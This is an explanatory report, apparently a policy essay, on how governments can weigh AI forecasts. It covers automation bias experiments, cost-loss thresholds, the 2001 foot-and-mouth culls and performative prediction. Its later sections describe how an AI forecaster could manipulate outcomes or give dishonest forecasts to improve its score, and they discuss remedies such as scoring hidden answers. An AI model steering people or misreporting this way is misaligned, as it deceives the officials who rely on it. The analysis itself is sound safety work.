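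*Interview data on "Mobility- and behaviour-based early-warning system"* (Metz, 2023) covers interviews with staff of the regional bodies that manage disasters and crises in the Netherlands. Some of these staff produced or interpreted the science, while others worked out what it meant for policy. Whether policymakers considered a model at all depended partly on whether they trusted the adviser who brought it to them.

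The people closest to the science worried more about uncertainty than those who dealt with its policy implications. Warnings about uncertainty can therefore disappear before a forecast reaches senior officials. A modeler might expect 200 to 600 hospital admissions, an adviser might shorten this to "about 400", and a minister might then plan for 400 beds. Nobody has said anything false, but the minister doesn't know that 600 patients might arrive.

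Research from other countries also suggests that these advisers matter. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, a review of published cases, lists government staff who can interpret models as one of the things that help officials use modelling. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* draws on interviews with modelers, advisers and decision-makers, and identifies relationships as one of four essentials, along with data, systems and communication. These are mostly the views of people who worked on the response, so they are better evidence of how advice reached ministers than of whether it improved decisions.

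An AI forecaster has no working relationship with a minister. If nobody in the department knows the system's record and limits, the minister has to rely on general feelings about AI, and may trust the forecast too much or too little. An agency should therefore appoint someone who presents the forecasts, can explain when the system has failed before, and will still be in the job when the outcome is known. The agency should also check that the range around a forecast is kept each time someone rewrites it, especially if officials use another AI system to summarize it.

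### When people follow AI advice too readily

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a national security task. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

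People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among people who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people felt, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake and only a picture to judge, so the results may not apply to officials who have a week to consider a forecast. Still, they suggest that a short introduction to AI could move officials from excessive distrust to excessive trust, so training should include cases where the system was wrong.

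Officials don't always defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to help identify benefit fraud and had wrongly accused thousands of parents. The scandal had probably made civil servants more careful.

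Two studies published in 2025 tested language models as forecasting assistants, with apparently opposite results. In the first, José Parra-Moyano and colleagues asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict the chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then discussed their predictions with colleagues, and half consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The difference in accuracy could be luck, because the managers forecast only one company's shares and a sharp rise in the price would have favoured the optimists. The rise in confidence after using ChatGPT is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on what the shares did.

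In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant told to follow the methods of superforecasters, and others could consult one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that did not give forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

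Participants may have recognized the second assistant's bad habits, or its errors may have happened to do little harm on those six questions. Six questions are too few to tell which, so the higher scores don't show that participants could recognize bad advice. To test that, an agency would have to plant some answers it knows are wrong and count how many its officials accept.

All these experiments used systems much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. As systems improve, people lose more by ignoring their advice, but bad advice may also become harder to spot. Someone who has seen 50 sensible answers in a row is less likely to examine the next one closely.

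### Official use of AI forecasters by late 2026

Weather services have gone furthest in using AI to make forecasts. Central banks have experimented with more traditional machine learning. In 2023, economists at the European Central Bank reported that a method combining many decision trees forecast euro area inflation about as well as the best standard models and surveys of professional forecasters. Such a model learns from economic data, not news reports, and does not produce written explanations.

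There is much less public evidence of governments using language models to forecast wars, elections or the effects of policies. In 2022, the National Intelligence Council planned a platform that combines people's forecasts. Informal use is harder to measure. Without central tracking, Britain's defense ministry would struggle to find out how often ministers had received a probability produced by a language model, or whether its staff were ignoring good forecasts or accepting bad ones.

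Agencies that build their own system will have trouble judging it. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had recently won prizes in an AI competition. Even these winners found it hard to know how well their bots were doing. They often added complicated features that didn't help, and they tested changes piecemeal, when an opportunity came up.

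One bot builder recalled that, to answer a question about a number of cities, the bot took a screenshot of a web page and counted 29 dots on it. A story like this makes a system seem impressive, but judging its accuracy requires a score on many questions. If prize-winning builders can't judge their own bots from experience, an official who has used one for a few weeks can't either.

### What people learn by making a forecast

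Harford compares asking AI for a forecast with asking it for an essay. However good the essay, the person who requested it has missed the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting. Similarly, a scenario exercise is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. He suggests this is because good forecasting requires an open mind.

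The intelligence study offers some evidence that understanding the reasoning behind a forecast is more useful than having the number alone. After reading the reports, the five analysts moved their own forecasts away from a report's forecast 37 times, and 32 of those changes made them more accurate. Only 72 of their 153 moves towards a report's forecast improved accuracy. Stastny and Lehner think the analysts used the reports' analysis of causes to reach better conclusions than the reports' authors had. The 37 cases are few, and reading the reports did not make the analysts significantly more accurate overall. Still, readers given only a probability could not have corrected it in this way.

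The comparison with essays is limited because students write essays to learn, while a ministry needs a forecast to make a decision. If an AI system is clearly more accurate, the ministry shouldn't use a worse forecast just to train its staff. Ministers would also lose little, since they seldom made the forecasts themselves. The loss would fall mainly on analysts, who would get less practice at the judgment they need to notice the system's errors. They would also get less feedback, because if they left every forecast to AI, they would have none of their own to score. Friedman suspects that officials are overconfident partly because hardly anyone scores their judgments.

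An agency can keep much of the benefit by having analysts write down their own probability and main reasons before they see the system's forecast. This takes a few minutes and prevents them from just copying it. It also shows which mistake they tend to make. Suppose an analyst writes 40%, the system gives 70%, and the analyst's final forecast is 45%. One case proves nothing, but after a few hundred the agency can compare all three sets of forecasts with the outcomes. Analysts are ignoring good advice if the system's forecasts score much better than their final ones, and following bad advice if their first forecasts score better than their final ones.

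## Deciding how far to act on a forecast

Most agencies will have to decide how far to act on forecasts long before they have scored hundreds of them. Officials can instead work out how probable an event would have to be for acting to make sense. They then need to judge only whether the true probability is above or below that level, which is often easier than estimating the probability itself.

### The cost-loss rule

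Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while the precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C/L

Suppose an energy ministry fears that a gas pipeline will fail this winter and cause £100 million of damage. In autumn it can prevent the damage by spending £5 million to store gas, which makes sense if the chance of failure is above 5%. By January it is too late to store gas, and the ministry can prevent the damage only by shutting factories for ten weeks at a cost of £50 million, which makes sense only if the chance is above 50%.

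Few precautions work perfectly. If the stored gas prevented only 80% of the damage, the threshold would rise to 5/80, or 6.25%. If a government couldn't recover from the loss, it should act at a lower probability than C/L, because the rule counts every pound equally.

Now suppose that similar pipelines have failed in 2% of winters, but an AI system puts the chance at 60% this time. Nobody at the ministry can check why. A simple compromise is to average the two figures, giving the AI's figure a weight w:

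probability = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 2% = 2% + w × 58 points

To reach the 5% threshold for storing gas, w, the weight given to the AI forecast, has to be at least 3/58, or about 5%. To reach the 50% threshold for shutting the factories, it has to be at least 48/58, or about 83%. An official who gives the forecast a weight anywhere from 10% to 70% should therefore store the gas but not shut the factories, so the ministry doesn't need a general policy on whether to trust the system.

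### Where averaging fails

The weight is itself a guess. Any weight above about 5% leads to the same decision about storing gas, so the exact figure hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for the factories, because two sensible officials could easily choose weights of 75% and 90%, which give probabilities of 45.5% and 54.2%.

The method of averaging also matters. Many forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which keeps the result closer to a very low forecast. With a weight of 10% on the AI, the ordinary average is 7.8% and the log-odds average is about 3%, so the ministry would store gas only if it used the ordinary average. With the log-odds method, it would have to give the AI a weight of about 22% to justify storing gas.

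Averaging can also count the base rate twice. A good system has probably started from the 2% and adjusted for evidence such as a report of corrosion. Pulling its answer back towards 2% gives that evidence too little weight.

The most serious problem is that the system may be reliable on some questions and not on others. Suppose it gave a probability of about 60% to each of 100 past events, and the base rate for such events was 2%. It had inspection data for 50 of them, and 28 of those happened. It had only alarming news stories for the other 50, and three of those happened. Overall, 31% of the events happened, which corresponds to giving the forecast a weight of 50%. But 31% is wrong for both groups. The chance is 56% with inspection data, which is enough to justify shutting the factories, and 6% with news stories alone.

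An agency with such a record should use the results for similar questions rather than a single weight. Most strategic forecasts have no such record, and the base rate and the forecast may both be wrong in the same direction, as they were for the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026.

### Actions that need less certainty

When the probability is this unclear, officials may do better to look for a different action than to argue about the number. They can choose a *robust* one, which does tolerably well in many possible futures. The table gives the total cost, in millions of pounds, of four plans for the pipeline, now allowing for a failure that lasts all winter.

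| Plan | No failure | One-month failure | All-winter failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Store a month's gas | 5 | 5 | 205 |
| Store gas and reserve tankers | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Build a second pipeline | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Storing gas and reserving tankers never costs over £20 million more than the best plan for whichever future occurs. Each of the other plans costs at least £90 million more than the best plan in some future. But this robust plan costs £15 million more than storage alone unless the failure lasts all winter, when it saves £145 million. Its expected cost is therefore lower than that of storage alone only if the chance of an all-winter failure is above 15/160, or about 9%. Deciding whether to choose a robust plan still requires a probability, although a rough one is often enough.

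Officials can also gather more evidence before deciding, or take a step they can reverse. Suppose that in January a week-long inspection would show for certain whether the pipeline will fail, but a quarter of failures would happen before the inspection finished. Shutting the factories costs £5 million a week. The table gives the average cost of each choice in millions of pounds, ignoring the price of the inspection.

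| Choice | 20% chance of failure | 60% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 60 |
| Shut factories for ten weeks | 50 | 50 |
| Inspect first, then shut them if necessary | 12 | 35 |
| Shut them during the inspection, then decide | 14 | 32 |

Inspecting first is cheapest at 20%, and a temporary shutdown is cheapest at 60%. Either is much better than committing to ten weeks or doing nothing. The temporary shutdown costs £5 million even if the pipeline is sound, and it stays cheap only if ministers reopen the factories. A measure that is easy to reverse in principle can be hard to end once some people benefit from it or fear being blamed for lifting it.

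Delay is the greater risk when the damage grows during the wait, when the cheap option is about to expire, or when better evidence won't arrive in time. If the ministry waits until January to be sure about the pipeline, it loses the chance to store gas for £5 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, bringing many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They think some of these decisions could be left until later AI systems can help, but others can't wait. For example, an agreement to share power over advanced AI may be feasible only before anyone has that power. Their argument depends on progress being that fast, but chances to act can also expire when change is slower.

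Finally, officials can agree on *warning signs* in advance. They write down what they will measure, what level would make them act, what they would do and who would do it. Monitoring costs money, and some alarms will be false. Warning signs are most useful where people would otherwise keep finding reasons to wait.

### The foot-and-mouth culls of 2001

During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government took an irreversible step on the advice of models it couldn't verify. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries that have it lose much of their trade in livestock. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) recounts that the agriculture ministry had planned for the most likely scenario, in which no more than ten farms would have the virus at once. When vets confirmed the first case on February 20, at least 57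 farms already had it.

The ministry restricted animal movements around the first cases on February 21 but didn't ban them nationwide until February 23. It thought local controls would be enough and that the evidence didn't justify a national ban. The ministry could have lifted a ban within days, but two days of livestock sales could spread the virus a long way.

The forecasts soon changed. On March 4 the ministry advised that the epidemic might peak within the week. On March 11 the minister, Nick Brown, told the BBC that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day his own scientists reported that there might be 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total, according to the *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*, from the official inquiry led by Iain Anderson. The final count was 2,026, so the forecast from the ministry's model was close.

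A warning sign agreed in advance could have helped. The National Audit Office found that the ministry had believed it could manage with private contractors if there were no more than about ten new cases a day. By the second week of March there were 20 a day, but the ministry did not agree on army support until March 14. Anderson's inquiry concluded that the army should have arrived sooner.

Academic modelers then advised the government to kill animals on infected farms within 24 hours of a report, and those on neighboring farms within 48 hours, without waiting for signs of disease. One of the modelers was Neil Ferguson, who later led the work on Imperial's Report 9. In its published analysis, his team favored killing all livestock within about 1.5 kilometers of an infected farm, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*. The government officially introduced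 the cull of neighboring farms, known as the contiguous cull, on March 27. A month later it exempted some cattle and rare breeds.

By September, the government had killed more than six million animals, over four million to control the disease and over two million for welfare reasons, because farmers couldn't move them to fresh pasture or to market. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the total at about ten million. The contiguous cull was only part of this, killing 1.2 million animals on neighboring farms according to the Independent's *Missed warnings and panic spending*. The table shows why farms lost their animals, using data from *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009).

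| Reason for the cull | Farms |
|---|---|
| Confirmed infection | 2,026 |
| Suspected infection | 250 |
| Neighbor of an infected farm, or another likely contact | 5,312 |
| Within 3 km of an infected farm, or part of a local cull | 3,260 |

The main criticism came from veterinary scientists. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue that the spread of infection was under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. They credit the movement ban and the traditional policy of killing infected herds and those known to have been exposed. They also call the models "severely flawed", because modelers used data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate counts of livestock and improbable assumptions about how infected animals shed the virus. When scientists tested sheep from the separate 3-kilometer cull, they found infection in only one flock.

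The timing is strong evidence that the contiguous cull didn't turn the epidemic around. A speaker at a 2002 debate made the same point, noting that local control centers received their instructions eight days after the peak (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2002). But the timing doesn't show whether the cull shortened the rest of the epidemic, which lasted another six months.

The modelers' defense concerns those later months. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without the contiguous cull. By their count, 10,598 farms lost their livestock in the real epidemic, which lasted 220 days. In the simulations without the cull, an average of 13,145 farms lost theirs and the epidemic lasted an average of 346 days. The researchers also found that officials had chosen farms badly, often killing small flocks of sheep when large cattle herds posed more risk. Those choices probably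 added 1,000 to 2,000 farms to the total, but the cull still reduced losses overall.

Their argument for acting under uncertainty resembles the cost-loss rule. In simulated outbreaks that began in Surrey, where there is little livestock, the cull raised the average number of farms affected from 30 to 32. In those that began in Devon, it lowered the average from 1,029 to 469. An unnecessary cull would therefore add a few affected farms, while failing to cull when it was needed could add hundreds.

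This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the model that the critics reject. Tildesley and colleagues fitted the model to the 2001 epidemic, and one of them had built the original version. Their 95% range for an epidemic without the cull was 9,499 to 16,188 farms, which includes the actual number. They also judged the cull only by how many farms lost their animals and how long the epidemic lasted, leaving out farmers' distress and tourism's lost income, so their C and L differed from the government's.

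The model reproduced the regional pattern well, but its simulations captured only about 12% of the farms that reported infection, according to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*. That made it good enough for deciding where to send vets but a weak basis for killing a particular herd. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates as low as a few percent for the share of pre-emptively culled farms that were infected. At 3%, killing 100 herds would remove three infected ones and 97 healthy ones. If removing infected herds were the only benefit, the cull would save farms overall only if each infected herd would otherwise have led to the loss of more than 32 others. The modelers reply that killing healthy herds also helps, because it leaves the virus fewer places to spread.

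Vets' judgment wasn't reliable either. Anderson's inquiry reports that when vets had sheep slaughtered on suspicion, only 5–10% of the cases tested were positive. Giving vets more discretion would have spared some healthy herds, but nobody could be sure which ones.

Both sides agreed on killing infected herds quickly. In the simulations, meeting the 24-hour and 48-hour targets without any contiguous cull lowered the losses from 13,145 farms to 11,894, about half the reduction that the contiguous cull achieved. The Independent reports that officials met the deadline on only 14% of infected farms before March 27 and on 51% afterwards. Faster slaughter and the contiguous cull therefore began at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in the real data. Adding vets and slaughter teams in early March would have been a robust choice, because it would have helped whichever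 side was right about the models.

Vaccination was another option, and it leaves animals alive while evidence comes in. The government drew up plans to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria, but dropped them when farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers wouldn't support vaccination. It should have sought their agreement before the outbreak.

Ministers trusted the modelers, perhaps partly because they heard so little about uncertainty. The chief scientific adviser, David King, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the modeling had projected "what the outcome would be" under various policies. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with a scientific paper on the same model, which claimed only that the model could help to "explore the expected impact" of those policies. The advice was contested more than politicized. The disagreement was mainly between professions,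 and each side published data and assumptions that the other could challenge, but Kitching and colleagues also accused the modelers of "scientific opportunism".

### RAND's advice on preparing for advanced AI

Governments now face decisions about AI with even less evidence. In April 2026 the American research organization RAND published advice on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and advises against planning around a single date. It points out that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

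They have good reasons not to rely on a date. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and the median answer in one large expert survey moved 13 years earlier between two editions. They therefore separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government expertise in testing AI systems, from those that make sense only on one timetable. Strict near-term safety rules, for example, make sense only if AGI will come soon.

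When to act on a forecast should also depend on its subject. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, before companies release them. They would let help for displaced workers wait for actual job losses, but warn that governments need years to build the systems that deliver it.

Their advice is weaker on how much to spend. They acknowledge that a planner can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that the harms of overreacting, such as research that never gets done, are hard to see. Yet they advise planners not to debate precise probabilities. As the tanker example shows, planners need at least a rough probability to know when to stop adding precautions.

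Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. If AI systems automated more than half of AI research, for example, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and people may dispute what it means when it is reached. They note that AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

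That history also supports stronger commitments. A trigger that leads only to another meeting is easy to ignore. Governments could make modest, reversible responses automatic, such as extra testing or a pause of a few weeks before a release, and let ministers decide on drastic ones. They could also require ministers to publish their reasons when they decide not to respond.

Another recommendation is to ask how outcomes would change under different policies, since a government can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether it can do anything about it. This is right, but it requires causal forecasts, which AI systems still make poorly.

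### Widening an AI system's authority in stages

An agency can also limit its exposure by giving an AI system a little influence at first and more as it proves itself. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, sets out a formal version:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

If a fund's AI system recommends investing £80 million and its usual method recommends £20 million, an α of 25% leads to an investment of £35 million. Dixon's scheme raises or lowers α as evidence about the system accumulates, taking account of the system's measured reliability, how uncertain the situation is and how much harm a mistake would do. The system's stated confidence doesn't raise α. This matters because a system can easily express more certainty without being more accurate.

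Dixon compared the scheme with five simpler ones in simulations. The scheme scored best when the AI system was good, improving or fragile. When the system was consistently poor, the scheme did worse than pulling every recommendation strongly towards the established method. An agency with little reason to think a system is good should therefore start with that simpler approach.

These results are a reason to test staged authority, but not yet to rely on it. Dixon defined both the scheme and the score, and tested the scheme mainly on artificial data and past financial markets. A fund gets feedback every day and can invest any amount between two recommendations, whereas a ministry may get feedback once in ten years and has no middle option when deciding whether to slaughter a herd.

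For yes/no decisions, an agency could instead gradually widen the range of actions a forecast can trigger. At first, a high forecast would only prompt officials to collect more evidence. Once the system had clearly beaten the base rate on similar questions, its forecasts could justify cheap, reversible precautions. Officials would always need other evidence as well before taking irreversible steps. The agency should be quicker to reduce the system's authority than to extend it, and should start the process over for each new version. Even then, a system that did well on hundreds of small decisions might fail on the first large one, because large decisions often arise in conditions that the small ones didn't cover.

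### When the AI and human experts disagree

Officials should first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose the AI system puts the chance of a pipeline failure at 60%, engineers put it at 10%, and storing gas is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. The ministry should store the gas under either estimate and resolve the disagreement later.

If the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, officials should check that both forecasts address the same question, then give each forecaster the other's evidence and record any change in either forecast. An engineer who knows about an unpublished repair has a good reason to overrule the system. A feeling that 60% is too high is a much weaker one, unless the engineer has a record of being right about such cases. The exchange may also reveal which missing fact would settle the matter, such as the thickness of the pipe wall.

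If the system and the engineers still disagree, officials can require more agreement for more drastic steps. Suppose that failures occur in 2% of winters, that the system and the engineers each warn of 80% of them and give a false warning in 5% of other winters, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 winters.

| Who warns | Winters with a failure | Winters without | Chance of failure |
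|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 128 | about 25 | 84% |
| Only one | 64 | 931 | 6% |
| Neither | 8 | about 8,845 | 0.1% |

A warning from either side is enough to justify storing gas, and warnings from both justify shutting the factories. But the case for a shutdown depends heavily on the two sides' errors being independent. If half of each side's false warnings came from the same misleading reports, both would give a false warning in about 245 of the winters. The chance of failure after two warnings would then be only about 34%, too low for a shutdown.

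Sometimes people disagree about which losses matter most, not about how likely they are. Modelers in 2001 tried to minimize the number of farms that lost animals, while hotel owners cared more about how long visitors stayed away. *How scientific models both help and deceive us in decision making* (Massimi, 2023) reviews a book in which the scientist Erica Thompson argues that decisions require value judgments as well as predicted outcomes. No forecaster, human or AI, can make those judgments for a minister. Grimm and colleagues likewise hold that the decision-maker remains responsible for using a model's output.

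Decision-makers should therefore write down, before acting, the costs and losses they assumed, the resulting threshold for acting, the forecasts they received and how much weight they gave each. Afterwards, they can easily remember being more certain than they were.

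## Reviewing a forecast that may have changed the outcome

An agency that has kept a record of its decision can review the forecast behind it once it knows the outcome. Comparing the forecast with what happened is misleading if people acted on the forecast. If a town builds a barrier after a flood warning and stays dry, the warning looks wrong, but the outcome doesn't show whether the forecaster exaggerated the danger or the barrier worked.

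### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A *self-defeating* forecast becomes less accurate because people react to it. Suppose that a harm has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the chance by half a point:

chance of harm = 0.6 − (published forecast / 2)

If a harm has a 60% chance of happening without a warning, and a published forecast lowers that chance by half the published figure, then publishing 60% lowers it to 30%. A reviewer who looks back on 100 such warnings will find about 30 harms and conclude that the forecaster overstated the risk by a factor of two. Only a forecast of 40% would match the resulting chance, because 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4. But publishing 60% prevents more harm than publishing 40%, and publishing 100% would lower the chance to 10%. Officials therefore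 have a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop reacting.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak always happens without it, every possible forecast is wrong.

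A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Suppose depositors panic if a respected forecaster puts the chance of a bank failing at 50% or more. The bank has a 95% chance of failing if they panic and a 5% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are then both accurate, and both have an excellent expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecaster in effect chooses whether the bank survives, and no check of accuracy or calibration will reveal that choice.

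Such forecasts can be useful as shared targets. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that chipmakers felt they had to keep up with. They think optimistic forecasts about AI may also speed up its development by attracting money and talent.

Reviewers can't assume they know whether a forecast made its predicted outcome more or less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of prediction markets, argues that a falling public price can weaken a candidate further. But a high price can keep the favorite's supporters at home or motivate the opponent's.

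A forecaster with no skill can build up a record of accuracy if people adapt to its forecasts. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The system gave each player the same prediction in every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because players adapted to it. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could have thought that the system was learning. The rise doesn't prove that players were in awe of AI, since those who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to take the dollar as well.

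### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these effects. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the choice of model doesn't affect the data, but in this theory it does. In one example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that default risk in a group of borrowers depends on the bank's prediction as follows:

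chance of default = 0.16 + 0.2 × prediction

If the bank predicts that 16% will default, 19.2% do. It retrains its model on the new data, predicts 19.2%, and sees 19.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction soon settles at 20%, which matches the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* when retraining no longer changes it. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the model's influence is small enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) showed that a suitably adjusted form of retraining can also work when the influence is very large, if the data contain a stable signal.

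A stable model may not get the best score. If the bank predicts a 10% default rate, it charges less interest and 18% of borrowers default. The expected Brier score is then 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.08² = 0.154, compared with 0.16 for the accurate prediction of 20%. The 10% prediction is off by eight percentage points but scores better because the lower interest rate makes defaults rarer and therefore easier to predict.

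A stable model can also settle on a bad outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example in which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure are all accurate. If a forecaster covers many similar banks and keeps moving the forecast to the failure rate just observed, a forecast that starts at 55% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. The two track records end up looking equally good, although nine times as many banks fail in the second case.

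### Why an accurate AI may prefer predictable outcomes

The expected Brier score of an accurate forecast is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. A forecaster who can affect events may therefore earn a better (lower) score by making them more predictable. The writer Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, says that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to "make them be there".

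Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the accurate one if the forecast influences the outcome. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, the size of the distortion follows from a little calculus, provided that the best forecast lies between 0% and 100%:

published forecast − true chance = s × (published forecast − 50%)

Here s is the change in the true chance for each one-point increase in the forecast. In the first example, s is −0.5, and a forecast of 42.5% scores best even though the true chance is then 38.75%. For the loans, s is 0.2. The distortion is negligible for a forecaster nobody follows, but it could be large for an AI system that a thousand banks consult at once.

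An AI system could behave like this without any ambition. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it could happen. A system might compare possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever versions score best in use, and so select for versions that steer people. Even a system trained only on past events, which no answer could change, might start steering people once it infers that its answers have effects. These possibilities are reasons for concern, not evidence that any forecasting product steers people.

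A different scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules for yes/no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to the accurate one. But these rules penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for the same error near 50%. They also proved that no rule can bring the two forecasts arbitrarily close for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

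*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor on a fixed body of evidence. Developers would never use the effects of its published forecasts to train it or to choose its successor. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose own hidden goals cause serious harm. The proposal is still only a design, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. It also doesn't solve the bank example, because a predictor with no stake in the outcome would still have to publish either 5% or 95%.

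### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding a small random share of an AI system's answers. An automatic process scores the hidden answers, and the system gets no reward for the answers that people read. Influencing readers therefore doesn't increase its reward, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

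They tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden. But if it forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecasts that people read were wrong.

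That is a serious fault for an investor, but a minister often wants this kind of forecast. In the first example, the system would give 60%, the risk if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings, which people hope will not come true.

When an agency withholds a forecast to learn what happens without it, any harm from the missing forecast falls on the people in that case. A city can withhold one in twenty forecasts of which restaurants will fail an inspection, but no weather service should withhold a hurricane warning. The agency also can't act on a second system's forecast for a withheld case, because the outcome would no longer show what happens when nobody has a forecast.

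### Asking about each policy separately

Boeken and colleagues show that separate forecasts for each policy can be accurate even when no single forecast can be. In their epidemic example, the forecaster can truthfully say that an outbreak will happen without distancing and won't happen with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice of policy, so it fails if the forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government decides.

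Scoring such forecasts is also a problem because the agency sees only the result of the policy it chooses. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one program has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the agency chooses the better program, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says the better program has only a 20% chance, the agency chooses the worse one, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The agency doesn't discover the lie because it never tries the better program.

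One remedy is to subtract the score a perfect forecast would have earned, which the ministry can estimate if it has several similar cases. That score is 0.25 for the better program and 0.1875 for the worse one, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the forecaster still loses nothing by lying. To penalize the lie, the ministry has to use the program with the better forecast in most towns and the other program in a few towns chosen at random. It can do this only when both programs are acceptable.

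Boeken and colleagues also consider paying the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen policy turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This gives the forecaster and the ministry the same aim. But the ministry has to put a value on every possible outcome in advance, and people may disagree about those values more than about the forecast.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson would score each forecaster by how far it beats its rivals, much like the contract that Barreras and Riascos designed to deter uninformed forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both say 20% for the better program. If one switches to the true figure of 50%, and the ministry acts on the more hopeful forecast, it chooses that program. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster leads by 0.09. Forecasters no longer gain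 by steering the ministry towards a program whose outcome is easier to predict, because it is easier for their rivals to predict too.

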